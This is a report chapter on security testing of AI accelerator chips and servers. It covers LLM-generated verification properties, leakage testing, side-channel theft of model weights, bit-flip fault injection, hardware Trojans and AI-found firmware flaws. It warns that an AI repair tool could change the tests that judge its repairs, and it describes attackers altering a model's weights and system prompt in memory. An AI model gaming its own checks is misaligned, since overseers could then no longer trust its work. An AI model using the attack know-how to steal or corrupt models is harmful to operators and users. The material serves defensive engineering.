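*ATLAS* (Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks the design. It uses GPT-5 to turn the catalogue of hardware weaknesses into a database of threat models, matches these to assets in the RTL, writes properties and runs them in a commercial formal tool. On three chip designs with known flaws, it identified 39 of 48 weaknesses and wrote correct properties for 33 (69% of the 48). Without the database, a language model identified only 13. The researchers had no reference answers for five of the weaknesses and assumed the results were correct. Many of the misses involved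 behaviour that the documentation did not specify.

CHARGE, Tan and Sturton's system, works from the RTL and the catalogue, without needing documentation. Its properties caught 27 of 42 known flaws and one that nobody had listed. It missed four of the five flaws of type CWE-1220, the weakness in the NVDLA case. It also did worse on long modules. The modules containing flaws it missed averaged 872 lines, compared with 355 for those containing flaws it caught.

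Some of CHARGE's mistakes came from assuming the code was correct. One flawed design lacked a required transition between two states. The model inferred that the transition was not allowed and wrote a property that matched the flaw. Any system that infers a chip's intended behaviour from its actual behaviour can make this mistake.

ATLAS and CHARGE were both tested on designs from past hacking competitions. The flaws in those designs are public, so the language models may have seen them in training. But memorization alone can't explain the results, because the same models did much worse without the added structure.

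Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *SecRTL-Bench*, that avoids the old competition flaws. They inserted 413 flaws into 270 open-source designs and asked nine models to detect, locate and repair them. The table shows results for five models with access to the weakness catalogue. The overall score, out of 100, combines diagnosis and repair quality.

| Model | Detection rate | Repair passes functional tests | Repair passes security tests | Overall score |
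|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 73.9% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.2% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 50.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 69.3% | 63.4% | 61.0% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 68.5% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 34.5 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 90.9% | 41.7% | 28.2% | 19.9 |

The model with the highest detection rate had one of the lowest rates of successful repair. For all nine models, more repairs kept the design working than removed the flaw, so a team that ran only functional tests would accept some insecure repairs. The detection rate covers both flawed and clean designs, so it does not measure how often a model raised a false alarm.

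The models had more trouble finding flaws than repairing them. When Peng and colleagues gave them the type and exact location of each flaw, Gemini-4-Argon repaired 97.8% and GPT-6-Astra 97.3%. In another test, the models were told that a design contained a flaw and had to locate it. Telling them what the design was supposed to protect raised their average score by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the correct catalogue entry as well made almost no difference. This is a good reason to give an AI tool the chip's own threat model as well as a list of common weaknesses.

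The benchmark is probably easier than real work in one respect, since 331 of the 413 flaws change a single line. GPT-6.1-Sol created the flaws and the tests, and was also one of the models tested. Almost none of this evidence concerns accelerators. The NVDLA study covers one module, He and colleagues looked for functional bugs, and Paria and colleagues list AI accelerators among the designs that future competitions should include.

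### What people still have to check

Before signing off a property, the security architect should make sure that its requirement came from the threat model and not from the RTL alone. The block's designer can check the signals, the timing and any permitted information flows. Verification engineers should examine every assumption, confirm that the property's condition can occur and insert faults to see whether the property catches them.

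Model developers can help check assumptions about the chip's workload. For example, an assumption that jobs use only certain commands might be true of today's models but exclude a sequence that B could send on purpose. The proof would then not cover an attack that uses that sequence.

An AI tool that repairs a flaw should not be able to change the tests used to judge the repair. Peng and colleagues fixed their tests before inserting any flaws, and hid the original design from the agent that wrote the reference repairs. A chip team can do the same by having a different engineer approve the properties and locking them before repair begins. If a repair then fails a property, the engineer can change that property only after showing that it misstated the threat.

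## Measuring leakage and the effect of faults, in simulation and on the chip

Leakage and faults come in degrees, unlike a property about customer B's addresses, which is either true or false of the RTL. The RTL also omits much of the physics behind leakage and faults. Engineers can still test, in simulation before tape-out and on the chip afterwards, whether a secret changes a signal that an attacker can measure and whether a flipped bit changes the model's answer.

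### How the leakage test works

An evaluator could look for leaks by trying every known attack, but the list of attacks keeps growing. In 2011 Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed a shortcut in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. The evaluator doesn't have to extract a secret, only to show that the signal depends on it. The method is now known as test vector leakage assessment:

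1. Run the chip many times on one fixed input. Each time, record a trace, which is a series of power or radiation measurements taken during the run.
2. Do the same with a new random input each time. Mix the two kinds of run, so that a gradual change in temperature doesn't look like a leak.
3. For each instant in the traces, calculate the mean m, the standard deviation s and the number of traces n in each group, and from these t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).
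4. Raise an alarm if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

The t statistic is the difference between the two groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) fail a device only if t passes the limit of 4.5 at the same instant in two independent sets of data. One set isn't enough because a trace has so many instants that some can pass the limit by chance. If that happens about once in 100,000 tries, a trace with 400,000 measurements will contain about four false alarms.

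Suppose the means differ by 0.05 and both standard deviations are 1. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 3.5 and the chip passes, but with 40,000 t is about 7.1 and the chip fails. The expected value of t reaches the threshold of 4.5 at 16,200 traces per group, but a test of that size would miss the leak half the time because noise moves the result up or down. About 27,000 traces per group would give a 90% chance of finding the leak in one experiment.

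Whether a chip passes therefore depends on how many traces the evaluator collects. Goodwill and colleagues base this number on what an attacker could collect, so if the chip limits how often anyone can use a key, the evaluator works under the same limit. The threat model should state how many traces each attacker could collect.

The 2016 edition of ISO 17825, an international standard built on the test, instead sets 10,000 traces for one security level and 100,000 for the next. Whitnall and Oswald object in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that such a test can find evidence of a leak but can't prove there is none. They add that a large enough sample will always reveal some tiny difference. A useful report would give both the pass or fail result and the smallest leak the test had a good chance of finding.

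Goodwill and colleagues wrote their method for cryptographic chips, whose designers add circuits to hide the data. Most AI accelerators have no such circuits, so they will probably fail the test if the evaluator collects enough traces. For these chips, the number of traces needed to detect leakage is more informative than the failure itself.

The evaluator also has to choose what to vary. Varying the input at random shows whether users' data leaks. To test for leakage of A's weights, the evaluator keeps the input constant and compares a fixed weight with random ones. The formula also works for response times, with runs of two candidate architectures as the two groups. Accelerators usually take a fixed number of clock cycles for each operation (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*), so timing tends to reveal only coarse facts, such as how long a layer takes.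 RTL simulation counts clock cycles, so the team can measure this leak fairly well before tape-out, though without the delays on the host server.

### Estimating leakage before the chip exists

Power is harder to predict. The earliest estimates come from abstract models that architects write before any RTL. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues, 2023) uses SystemC, a C++-based modelling language, to describe an accelerator with a 3-by-3 grid of processing elements. Each element multiplies an input by a stored 8-bit weight, adds the result to a running total and passes the total on. The model estimates power from the bits that change in the adders and registers.

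The researchers then attacked the simulated traces in two ways. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight, works out how many register bits would change if the guess were right, and checks how closely this prediction follows the power trace. The right guess should match the trace most closely. In a template attack, the attacker first records how power varies with known weights on an identical device, then matches the victim's traces against those records.

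Without noise, both attacks recovered all nine weights, although correlation analysis had trouble separating values such as 23, 46 and 92, whose binary digits are the same but shifted. With noise, correlation analysis recovered all nine only when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 4, and none when it was below 3.5. The template attack still worked at a ratio of 2 with 15 traces per weight. More traces would help an attacker cope with more noise.

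To check their model, Nešković and colleagues compared it with a commercial tool that estimates power from a design's logic gates. For one processing element, the correlation between the two sets of traces was at most 0.65, so the SystemC model explained up to about 42% of the variation. For the whole grid, the rank correlation was only 0.27. They conclude with high confidence that the two simulations follow the same trends, but 0.27 is weak support for this, and they did not compare either simulation with a real chip.

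A model this rough can help architects compare two designs, for instance to see whether reordering the multiplications makes weights harder to guess. It isn't reliable enough to predict how many traces an attacker would need against the finished product.

Estimates improve once design tools have turned the RTL into gates. *Gate-Level Side-Channel Leakage Assessment with Architecture Correlation Analysis* (2022) presents a method that can trace leakage to a single gate, so a designer knows what to change. The method also needs far fewer traces than laboratory testing, because simulated traces contain no measurement noise. In the earlier example, if removing the noise cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, t would reach 4.5 after 162 traces per group instead of 16,200.

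Gate-level simulation leaves out some physical effects, such as leakage through electrical coupling between neighbouring wires. Using delays from the finished layout makes the simulation more realistic. Even so, according to *Leverage the Average* (2022), simulation can show that a design leaks but can't guarantee that it doesn't. A measurement on the chip includes every physical effect at once, plus noise.

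### Recovering weights from real chips

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues measured leakage from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which run neural networks in devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks, held an electromagnetic probe near each GPU and recovered weights from EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. They used the network's real design but filled it with random weights.

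A GPU can't add up thousands of products in one step, so it calculates a series of partial sums. Each new sum depends on the previous one, a known input and one or a few unknown weights. An attacker who knows the previous sum can therefore guess the next weight, predict how the register will change and compare the prediction with the measured radiation. After finding that weight, the attacker moves on to the next.

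Horvath and colleagues first had to find out when each weight affected the signal. They ran the leakage test on a device whose weights they could set, and about 30,000 traces were enough to locate the first weight. Recovering the values took much longer:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
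| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The whole network has millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues report that recovering each 16-bit weight takes six minutes, so a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years, although many machines could share the work. They consider a complete theft beyond their own means but possible for a well-funded company or state.

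A failed test at 30,000 traces shows that the chip leaks. An executive deciding whether to accept the risk also needs to know that exploiting the leak takes 20 million traces.

The measurements also revealed a leak outside the chip. On the Orin Nano, the main probe picked up no GPU signal over the chip's surface, but it picked one up at nearby capacitors. Those capacitors are on the circuit board, so a simulation of the chip's gates would not include them.

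Conditions on the real GPU also made the attack harder than a simulation would suggest. The clock was unstable and the GPU did not always run its threads at the same time, so the researchers had to align the traces before comparing them. Processing 16 images at once instead of one offered little protection, raising the number of traces needed to recover an 8-bit weight from 300,000 to about 500,000.

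Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but the owner of a camera or drone already has that access. Horvath and colleagues did not attack a data-centre GPU. They expect such an attack to cost more, because a large GPU has many more processing units and might need several probes.

On the example chip, a technician could place a probe but B could not. However, Lee and colleagues describe attacks that obtained power readings remotely through monitoring software, so the firmware engineers should check which power readings a customer's job can request, and how often.

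Some defences, such as circuits that combine the data with random values, have to be in the design before tape-out, but others may need only new software. For example, Horvath and colleagues propose, but do not test, a GPU program that starts each running total with the bias (a constant the network normally adds at the end) instead of zero. An attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which for 16-bit numbers means about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536.

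### Why the model decides how much harm a fault does

Attackers can cause faults by briefly disturbing the power supply or clock, by using lasers or electromagnetic pulses, or by Rowhammer. Heat, ageing and stray particles cause faults by accident. In each case, the harm depends on which bits flip, as Meta found with MTIA 2i.

A 16-bit floating-point number (float16) has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent sets the size of the number in powers of two, and the chip stores it with 15 added. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips do much less:

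| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a float16 number turns 0.5 into 32,768. Twice that exceeds the largest number float16 can hold, so the same flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into a value that is not a number (NaN). In bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, it turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most 128, half its range.

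In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found the same pattern in language models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google. The models recovered best from errors when they used quantised integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% without faults. Flipping the highest exponent bit of an intermediate value in float16 reduced this to 62.79%, while flips of other bits left it at 80.46% or more.

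When Huang and colleagues flipped a random bit at the same stage, the model scored 82.71%, a loss of 1.3 points. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16, and one-sixteenth of the 21-point loss from flipping that bit is also about 1.3 points. That bit could therefore account for almost all of the average loss, and an attacker would target it.

### Injecting faults at three levels

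Engineers can inject faults into the circuits, into the instructions of a running program or into the numbers of the model.

At the circuit level, Islam and colleagues describe SoFI, a formal method that takes the chip's security properties and a description of how an attacker causes faults, and assesses whether such faults could break the properties. On the example chip, an engineer could use a tool like this to look for faults that let B's job change the limits of its memory region. SoFI may misjudge an attack that causes faults in a way its users have not described. It covers the circuits' security rules but not the model's answers.

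**Model level.** AROMA, a tool from preliminary experiments by Islam and colleagues, simulates Rowhammer attacks on a model running on an accelerator shared with other customers. It does not represent any particular chip, so developers can't use it to determine whether an attacker could cause the simulated bit flips on a real one.

Huang and colleagues' tool, LLMFI, also works at this level. It flips bits in a language model's weights or intermediate values at a chosen layer and moment. Across three models and 13 tasks, the largest average loss from a random flip was about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on tasks such as writing code.

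NVBitFI injects faults at the instruction level by flipping bits in the registers of programs running on a real Nvidia GPU. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it and tested six small language models on an A100. The paper sorted the results into three types: the model's output didn't change, the program crashed, or the output was wrong without warning (silent data corruption).

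One random bit flip caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight did so in 85.6%. Crashes increased faster than silent errors, perhaps because a program that has crashed can't give a wrong answer. Most crashes came from damaged memory addresses, and an experimenter who changes only weights would never see that kind of damage.

Numerical errors caused 89% of the silent errors that Chai and colleagues examined. In one case, a bit flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from addresses that were wrong but still valid, so the program read or wrote the wrong data without crashing.

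Instruction-level injection is a compromise for most researchers, because simulating a GPU's internal circuits would be more accurate but far slower, and vendors don't publish the designs of current GPUs. A chipmaker has its own design, so it can inject faults into the RTL of one block, record how they appear at the block's outputs and reproduce those errors with a faster method. Neither of the language-model studies could do this for the A100.

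### What model developers and designers give each other

The table proposes four exchanges of information for the example chip, with an invented error rate.

| Information | From | Example | What the other team does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive parts of the model | Model developers | The output layer and the highest exponent bits | Puts the strongest error protection there |
| Tolerable error rate | Model developers | One altered answer in ten million from accidental faults | Chooses error correction and timing margins |
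| Output checks | Model developers | A checksum on certain multiplications | Provides circuits for the check and a way to report a failure |
| Realistic fault patterns | Designers and test engineers | Which bits flip together and how long an error lasts | Repeats the injection tests with those faults |

Developers should test the actual model to find its sensitive parts, because the published results disagree. Huang and colleagues found that errors in the early and middle layers did little damage, while errors in the last three or four layers did more. Chai and colleagues also found the output layer especially sensitive, but in one Llama model the first layer had an error rate close to 30%, far above the middle layers. The two studies used different models and different measures. Huang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Chai and colleagues counted any change in the output.

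A list of sensitive layers would also help an attacker choose a target, so the teams should treat it as an asset.

A tolerable error rate only makes sense for a whole fleet of chips. Suppose each chip has one uncorrected bit flip every 10,000 hours and 5% of flips alter an answer. A single chip would produce one altered answer about every 23 years, but a fleet of 10,000 would produce one every 20 hours. This calculation assumes that each flip affects at most one answer, but a flipped weight can affect many because it stays wrong until someone reloads it.

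Error correction often repairs single bit flips before they reach the model, so developers also need to test several flips in one memory word. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits of the same weight instead of one, Phi's average score over 13 tasks fell from 63.97% to 61.92%. Test engineers can check on the real chip whether such double flips occur and whether the memory reports them.

**Checksums** can catch errors in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. If the chip multiplies a matrix A by weights W to get Y, then multiplying the column totals of A by W should give the column totals of Y. If the two results differ by more than rounding can explain, the calculation went wrong. Huang and colleagues applied the check only to the more sensitive multiplications, about 31% of the total computation, and estimated that it would prevent 80 to 90%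 of the accuracy loss.

**Repeating the first token** (a word or part of one) has less overhead. The model generates the first token of its answer twice and starts again if the two differ. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught 82% of the harmful faults and increased the wait for the first token by 3.4%.

On the example chip, both checks will miss a bit that B has already flipped in A's stored weights. The chip will use the same wrong weight on both sides of the checksum and in both copies of the first token, so the results will agree. To detect the flip, the chip must keep a checksum from when A loaded the weights, store it where B can't change it, and regularly check the stored weights against it.

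### Telling an attack from an accident

Fault-injection studies measure what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects faults into matrix multiplications during training at higher rates than operators of large systems have reported, and calls its experiments stress tests. Operators have to measure the real rate on their own machines, as Meta did.

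Knowing that rate makes attacks easier to recognise. Accidental bit flips from stray particles should be scattered across chips and memory addresses. A defective part tends to repeat its errors on one chip, whoever is using it. An attacker's flips should occur more often in bits where a change does harm, and while the attacker's jobs are running. The GPUHammer attack flips bits in a GPU's memory, so operators can no longer assume that every flip is an accident.

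But when a check first fails, the operator knows only that a result is wrong. Both explanations call for the same first steps:

1. Stop sending work to the chip, but don't restart it yet.
2. Save the error counts, the firmware version, a list of the jobs that were running and, with A's permission, an encrypted copy of the weights in memory.
3. Run the affected requests again on another chip.
4. Alert both the hardware engineers and the security team.

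If only the hardware team responded, it might restart the chip and erase the evidence of an attack. The security team alone might spend days looking for an attacker while a faulty chip kept giving wrong answers.

Investigators can then test whether a defect or an attack caused the errors. A's developers compare the saved weights with the originals to see which bits changed. Test engineers run A's job on the suspect chip without B, then run both jobs on a healthy chip. Errors on the suspect chip without B suggest a defect, while errors on the healthy chip when B's job is running suggest an attack.

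Neither result is conclusive. B's job might be innocent but demanding enough to expose a weak chip. A defect can also be deliberate. The swapped adder wires that Heidary and Joardar describe, for example, would look like ordinary wear. If several chips from one production batch start failing in the same multipliers, the investigators should also check the factory and the supplier of the multiplier block.

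## Attacking the finished chip and the system around it

Leakage and fault tests each start from a known kind of attack, whereas in penetration testing the chip's makers ask skilled people to break in by any route they can find. Islam and colleagues list some of the attacks this can uncover, including attacks on the bootloader (the first program a chip runs) and microprobing, which means reading secrets by placing fine needles on the chip's wiring. They warn that the results depend heavily on the testers' expertise, especially when an attack is new. Engineers should therefore rule out the simple failures themselves before the testers start.

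### What to test first

An open debug port can make every other protection irrelevant, because whoever connects to it may be able to read keys and weights directly. When chips come back from the factory, the first security task is to confirm that the debug ports and test modes lock. Engineers need the same ports to get the chip working, so the laboratory should keep some chips open for diagnosis and lock others exactly as customers will receive them, then run the security tests on the locked ones.

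The table gives a possible order for the example chip.

| Step | What testers try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Debug ports and test modes | Connect to every port and request every test mode, including during start-up and after a reset | Any access without authorisation |
| 2. Secure boot and keys | Load firmware that is unsigned, altered, out of date or signed with a laboratory key | The chip runs it, or a key becomes readable |
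| 3. Boundaries between customers | Have B's job request A's addresses, read leftover data and send malformed commands | B reads, changes or blocks anything of A's |
| 4. Open-ended attack | Give an independent team a fixed time and stated access | The team reaches an asset on the list |

In the first step, if firmware locks the port, testers should try to connect before that firmware runs, while the port is still open.

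An attacker can undo some locks even after they have been set correctly. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes AMD firmware that failed to protect a lock bit, which is meant to freeze a setting. A privileged attacker could change the bit and install an older version of the firmware. Old firmware is useful to attackers because its signature may still be valid while its flaws are public. A secure-boot test that tries only unsigned firmware would miss this attack.

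Servers can contain forgotten service tools as well. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that many manufacturers leave a command shell in a server's boot firmware for repairs. Its commands can display and change physical memory. Secure Boot should allow only signed software to start, and many manufacturers remove or hide the shell's menu entry when it is on. But this doesn't delete the shell, so testers should look for other ways to start it.

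In the third step, engineers repeat some of the RTL checks with the real firmware setting the limits. Overlapping memory regions deserve particular attention. Another GCVE (2026) entry describes a weakness in AMD firmware, classified as poor handling of overlapping protected ranges, that could let a malicious hypervisor bypass the protection of a customer's memory. On the example chip, testers could ask the firmware to create overlapping regions for A and B and check that it refuses.

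They should also fill a core's working memory with a recognisable pattern during A's job, end the job, and then have B read everything it can. Some chips already defend against this. For example, IBM's Telum processor clears temporary data automatically, according to Islam and colleagues.

### Whether testers should see the design files

The independent team needs written terms that state how many weeks it has, how many chips it may destroy, which attacker it represents and which assets count as targets. Without them, a report that nobody broke in could follow anything from an afternoon's attempt to two months of expert work.

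The terms also have to say whether the team sees the RTL, firmware source and threat model.

| | With the design files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Where the time goes | Mostly on attacks | Largely on working out how the chip is built |
| What a break-in shows | The flaw exists, and usually where | An outsider can find it, and roughly how long that takes |
| What no break-in shows | The parts examined resisted that much effort | Little, because the testers may have run out of time |

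For most chips, it is better to give the hired testing team the design files. The team has only weeks to find attacks that outsiders can look for throughout the chip's service life, so hiding the files mainly wastes its time. The team can address the usual objection, that the results exaggerate the danger from outsiders, by recording which secret facts each successful attack needed and checking whether an outsider could discover them from a chip or a firmware update.

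Two teams working independently can also roughly estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the same easy flaws.

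### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose a tester finds that B's job reads one of A's numbers about once every ten minutes. The engineers can see only a hundred or so internal signals, and the chip's trace memory holds only a short recording. The mistake may have happened long before the wrong number appeared, and it may not happen again on the next run because the temperature and the timing of host requests will be slightly different.

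Emulation can recover some of the lost visibility:

1. The engineers shorten the test until it fails quickly. Ten minutes on a 1.35 GHz chip would take more than nine days on a 1 MHz emulator, but one second takes about 22 minutes.
2. They run the short version on the emulator with the same firmware and the same starting contents of memory.
3. If it fails there, they save the emulator's state just before the failure and load it into a simulator, which shows every signal. At 0.9 kHz, simulating one millisecond of the chip's operation takes about 25 minutes.
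4. If it doesn't fail there, they return to the chip and vary the voltage, temperature and clock speed.

A failure that appears in the emulator almost certainly comes from the logic or the firmware. One that appears only on the chip and stops when the clock slows down suggests a circuit that is too slow. Other failures are harder to diagnose, because the speeds of the memory and host link relative to the logic differ between the emulator and the chip. Two events that collide on the chip may never collide in the emulator, so the RTL may still be at fault even if the emulator doesn't reproduce the failure.

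### Looking for hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan may never cause a failure during testing, because it can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that no tester supplies. Islam and colleagues describe a neural network for finding Trojans in RTL, but a circuit added at the factory isn't in the RTL. Finding that circuit requires inspecting the manufactured chips.

Imaging is the most direct method. Inspectors strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout sent to the factory. In a test published in 2023 by Endres Puschner and colleagues, one team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and another team found 37 of them. It missed three in the 28-nanometre chip and none in the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells.

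Those are good results, but TSMC makes Microsoft's Maia 200 on a 3-nanometre process, with much smaller features and far more cells. Imaging also destroys the chip, so only a sample can be imaged. If every chip came from the same altered masks (the stencils that print the circuits), a sample of one would be enough. If the factory altered only one chip in ten, a random sample of ten would include at least one altered chip about 65% of the time.

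Comparing a photograph of the chip with its layout finds only what the factory changed. If the supplier of a licensed block put a Trojan into the block's design, the Trojan appears in both the layout and the photograph, so the two match.

**Electrical measurement** leaves the chip intact. Inspectors measure a suspect chip's power, delay or radiation and compare the results with those from trusted chips. To establish that baseline, they can measure a sample of chips, then image them to confirm that they contain nothing extra.

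Even untampered chips draw different amounts of power, because layer thickness and transistor size vary slightly from chip to chip. Suppose that power normally varies between chips by 5% (one standard deviation) and that a hidden circuit adds 0.05%, the most that the HAMLOCK circuits added in the two larger accelerators. The extra power is then a hundredth of the normal variation. Inspectors would need about 180,000 trusted chips and as many suspect ones for the difference between the two groups' average power to reach three times its uncertainty. Measuring one chip repeatedly would not help, because the variation is between chips.

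Inspectors can do much better by measuring a small area of the chip. A circuit that adds 0.05% to the whole chip's power adds 5% to the power of the region containing it, if that region draws 1% of the total. On AI accelerators, inspectors can also compare the many identical cores within a chip. This removes most of the variation between chips, but it would miss a Trojan copied into every core.

It is unclear how small a circuit these methods can find on a real accelerator. In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues reported that they could detect Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. They used power simulations of much simpler designs, so their result only suggests what might be possible.

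### Changing a model through the server

An accelerator that passes all these tests still depends on the server around it. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated that someone who controls part of a server can alter a model's weights after the server has loaded them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration, which used an Nvidia platform.

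The researchers raised a model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan, and they made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that Eclypsium estimates the attack takes under a minute, and that the user would notice nothing.

Checking the model's file would not reveal the change, because the attacker alters the copy in memory. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between what the operator loaded and what is running (International Business Times, *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds*, 2026). The same gap affects system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe software components (Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026).

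*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) gives two main conditions for the attack. The attacker must first get into either the data processing unit (DPU), a small computer inside the server that handles network traffic, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), another small computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain protective settings must also be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

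Nvidia reportedly replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block these routes. This is compatible with Eclypsium's finding, because its demonstration assumed those protections were off. Eclypsium also accepts that the protections work only as well as operators configure them. Neither company's published position shows how many AI servers run without them.

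It is realistic to assume that an attacker can gain access to a BMC. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it benefits from alarm about this kind of attack, but two independent hardware specialists whom CNN consulted found its results credible.

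For the example chip, the register of assumptions should list the memory protections, with the data-centre operator as owner. To test them, a tester should take control of a DPU in a spare server, try to read a marked area of memory and confirm that the attempt fails. Reading the configuration file isn't enough. The operator should repeat the test after firmware updates, which can reset protective settings.

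Repeated checks of the weights in memory, already needed against B's bit flips, could catch some of these changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing cryptographic fingerprints on the GPU, so that the check is fast enough for models larger than 100 GB. The check would have to run repeatedly to detect a change made after loading, and it would miss an altered system prompt unless the fingerprint covered that too. An attacker with enough control of the server might also alter the check.

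### An 18-year-old flaw in boot firmware

Attackers can also take over a server before its operating system starts. In accounts published in late November 2026, Google and Anthropic described how their AI models had independently found a flaw that makes this possible. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their boot firmware.

Companies often start servers over a network when they install many at once. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains that an attacker who can reach a server during this process can overflow a fixed area of its memory by sending oversized error messages. The attacker needs no password. The server will at least crash, and an attacker who knows its exact firmware version can run code on it. In Google's laboratory, researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating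 system while Secure Boot was still on.

In the threat model for the example chip, such a flaw gives someone on the data centre's network a host administrator's access. A team that had treated the two as separate attackers would have to reconsider every threat it had dismissed because only an administrator could carry it out.

The two companies worked differently:

- **Google** found the flaw in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. The system compares candidate findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the report. Google's team then built the working attack.
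- **Anthropic** found it in early September with an unreleased research model that had only the code to work from. The model also wrote a fix, tests for it and rules for detecting attacks, which researchers checked before sending the fix to EDK II's maintainers.

The flaw dates from April 2008, and people had many chances to find it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that maintainers revised the code four times and that auditors and fuzzing projects also examined it. Quarkslab's *pixiefail nine vulnerabilities in tianocores edk ii ipv6 network stack* describes nine other flaws that the security firm had found in the same networking package. The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, although much of the world's server hardware relied on it.

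AI review of firmware source code is now good enough that a chip company should run it before every release. Islam and colleagues warned in 2025 about dependence on human experts, but that warning already applies less to firmware. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, though. Both systems also had source code to read, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether AI can find a faulty circuit in a finished chip by experiment.

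Repairs are now the slower part. EDK II's maintainers merged the fix on 15 October, but each server maker then had to build and release its own firmware. HPE's fixed versions date from 11 to 13 November, about six months after Google's discovery, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) says there were no known attacks as of 2 December but notes reports of exploit code in three public repositories.

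The backlog goes well beyond this flaw. By 2 November Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. A chip company that adopts AI review will need engineers to fix the flaws found, and should plan that staffing before the reports arrive.

### Reviews by outsiders

Published reviews by outsiders give customers more evidence than a chip maker's own testing, because the maker chooses the testers and can keep the results private. Google has carried out several such reviews with the manufacturers' help. In 2022 it published a review of the firmware on the security processor that manages protected virtual machines in AMD's server chips. In a nine-month review of Intel's TDX, published in 2023, Google's researchers examined 81 possible ways to attack it, confirmed 10 security flaws and prompted five further changes to strengthen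 the design.

These reviews are among the best public evidence about the security of confidential computing, but each covers only what was in its scope. EntrySign, AMD's microcode flaw, already existed when Google reviewed AMD's security firmware, but Google disclosed it almost three years later. DDRop, a physical attack, has since defeated both companies' protections.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, has been trying since 2023 to make outside reviews routine. Under its SAFE programme, a device maker hires an approved security firm to examine its firmware, and the firm issues a short public report that identifies the version it examined. Customer A could then use attestation to check that the example chip is running that version. The review doesn't cover later updates, so the chip's maker should schedule a new one whenever it changes the firmware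 substantially.

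## Connecting the two sets of checks and deciding whether to release

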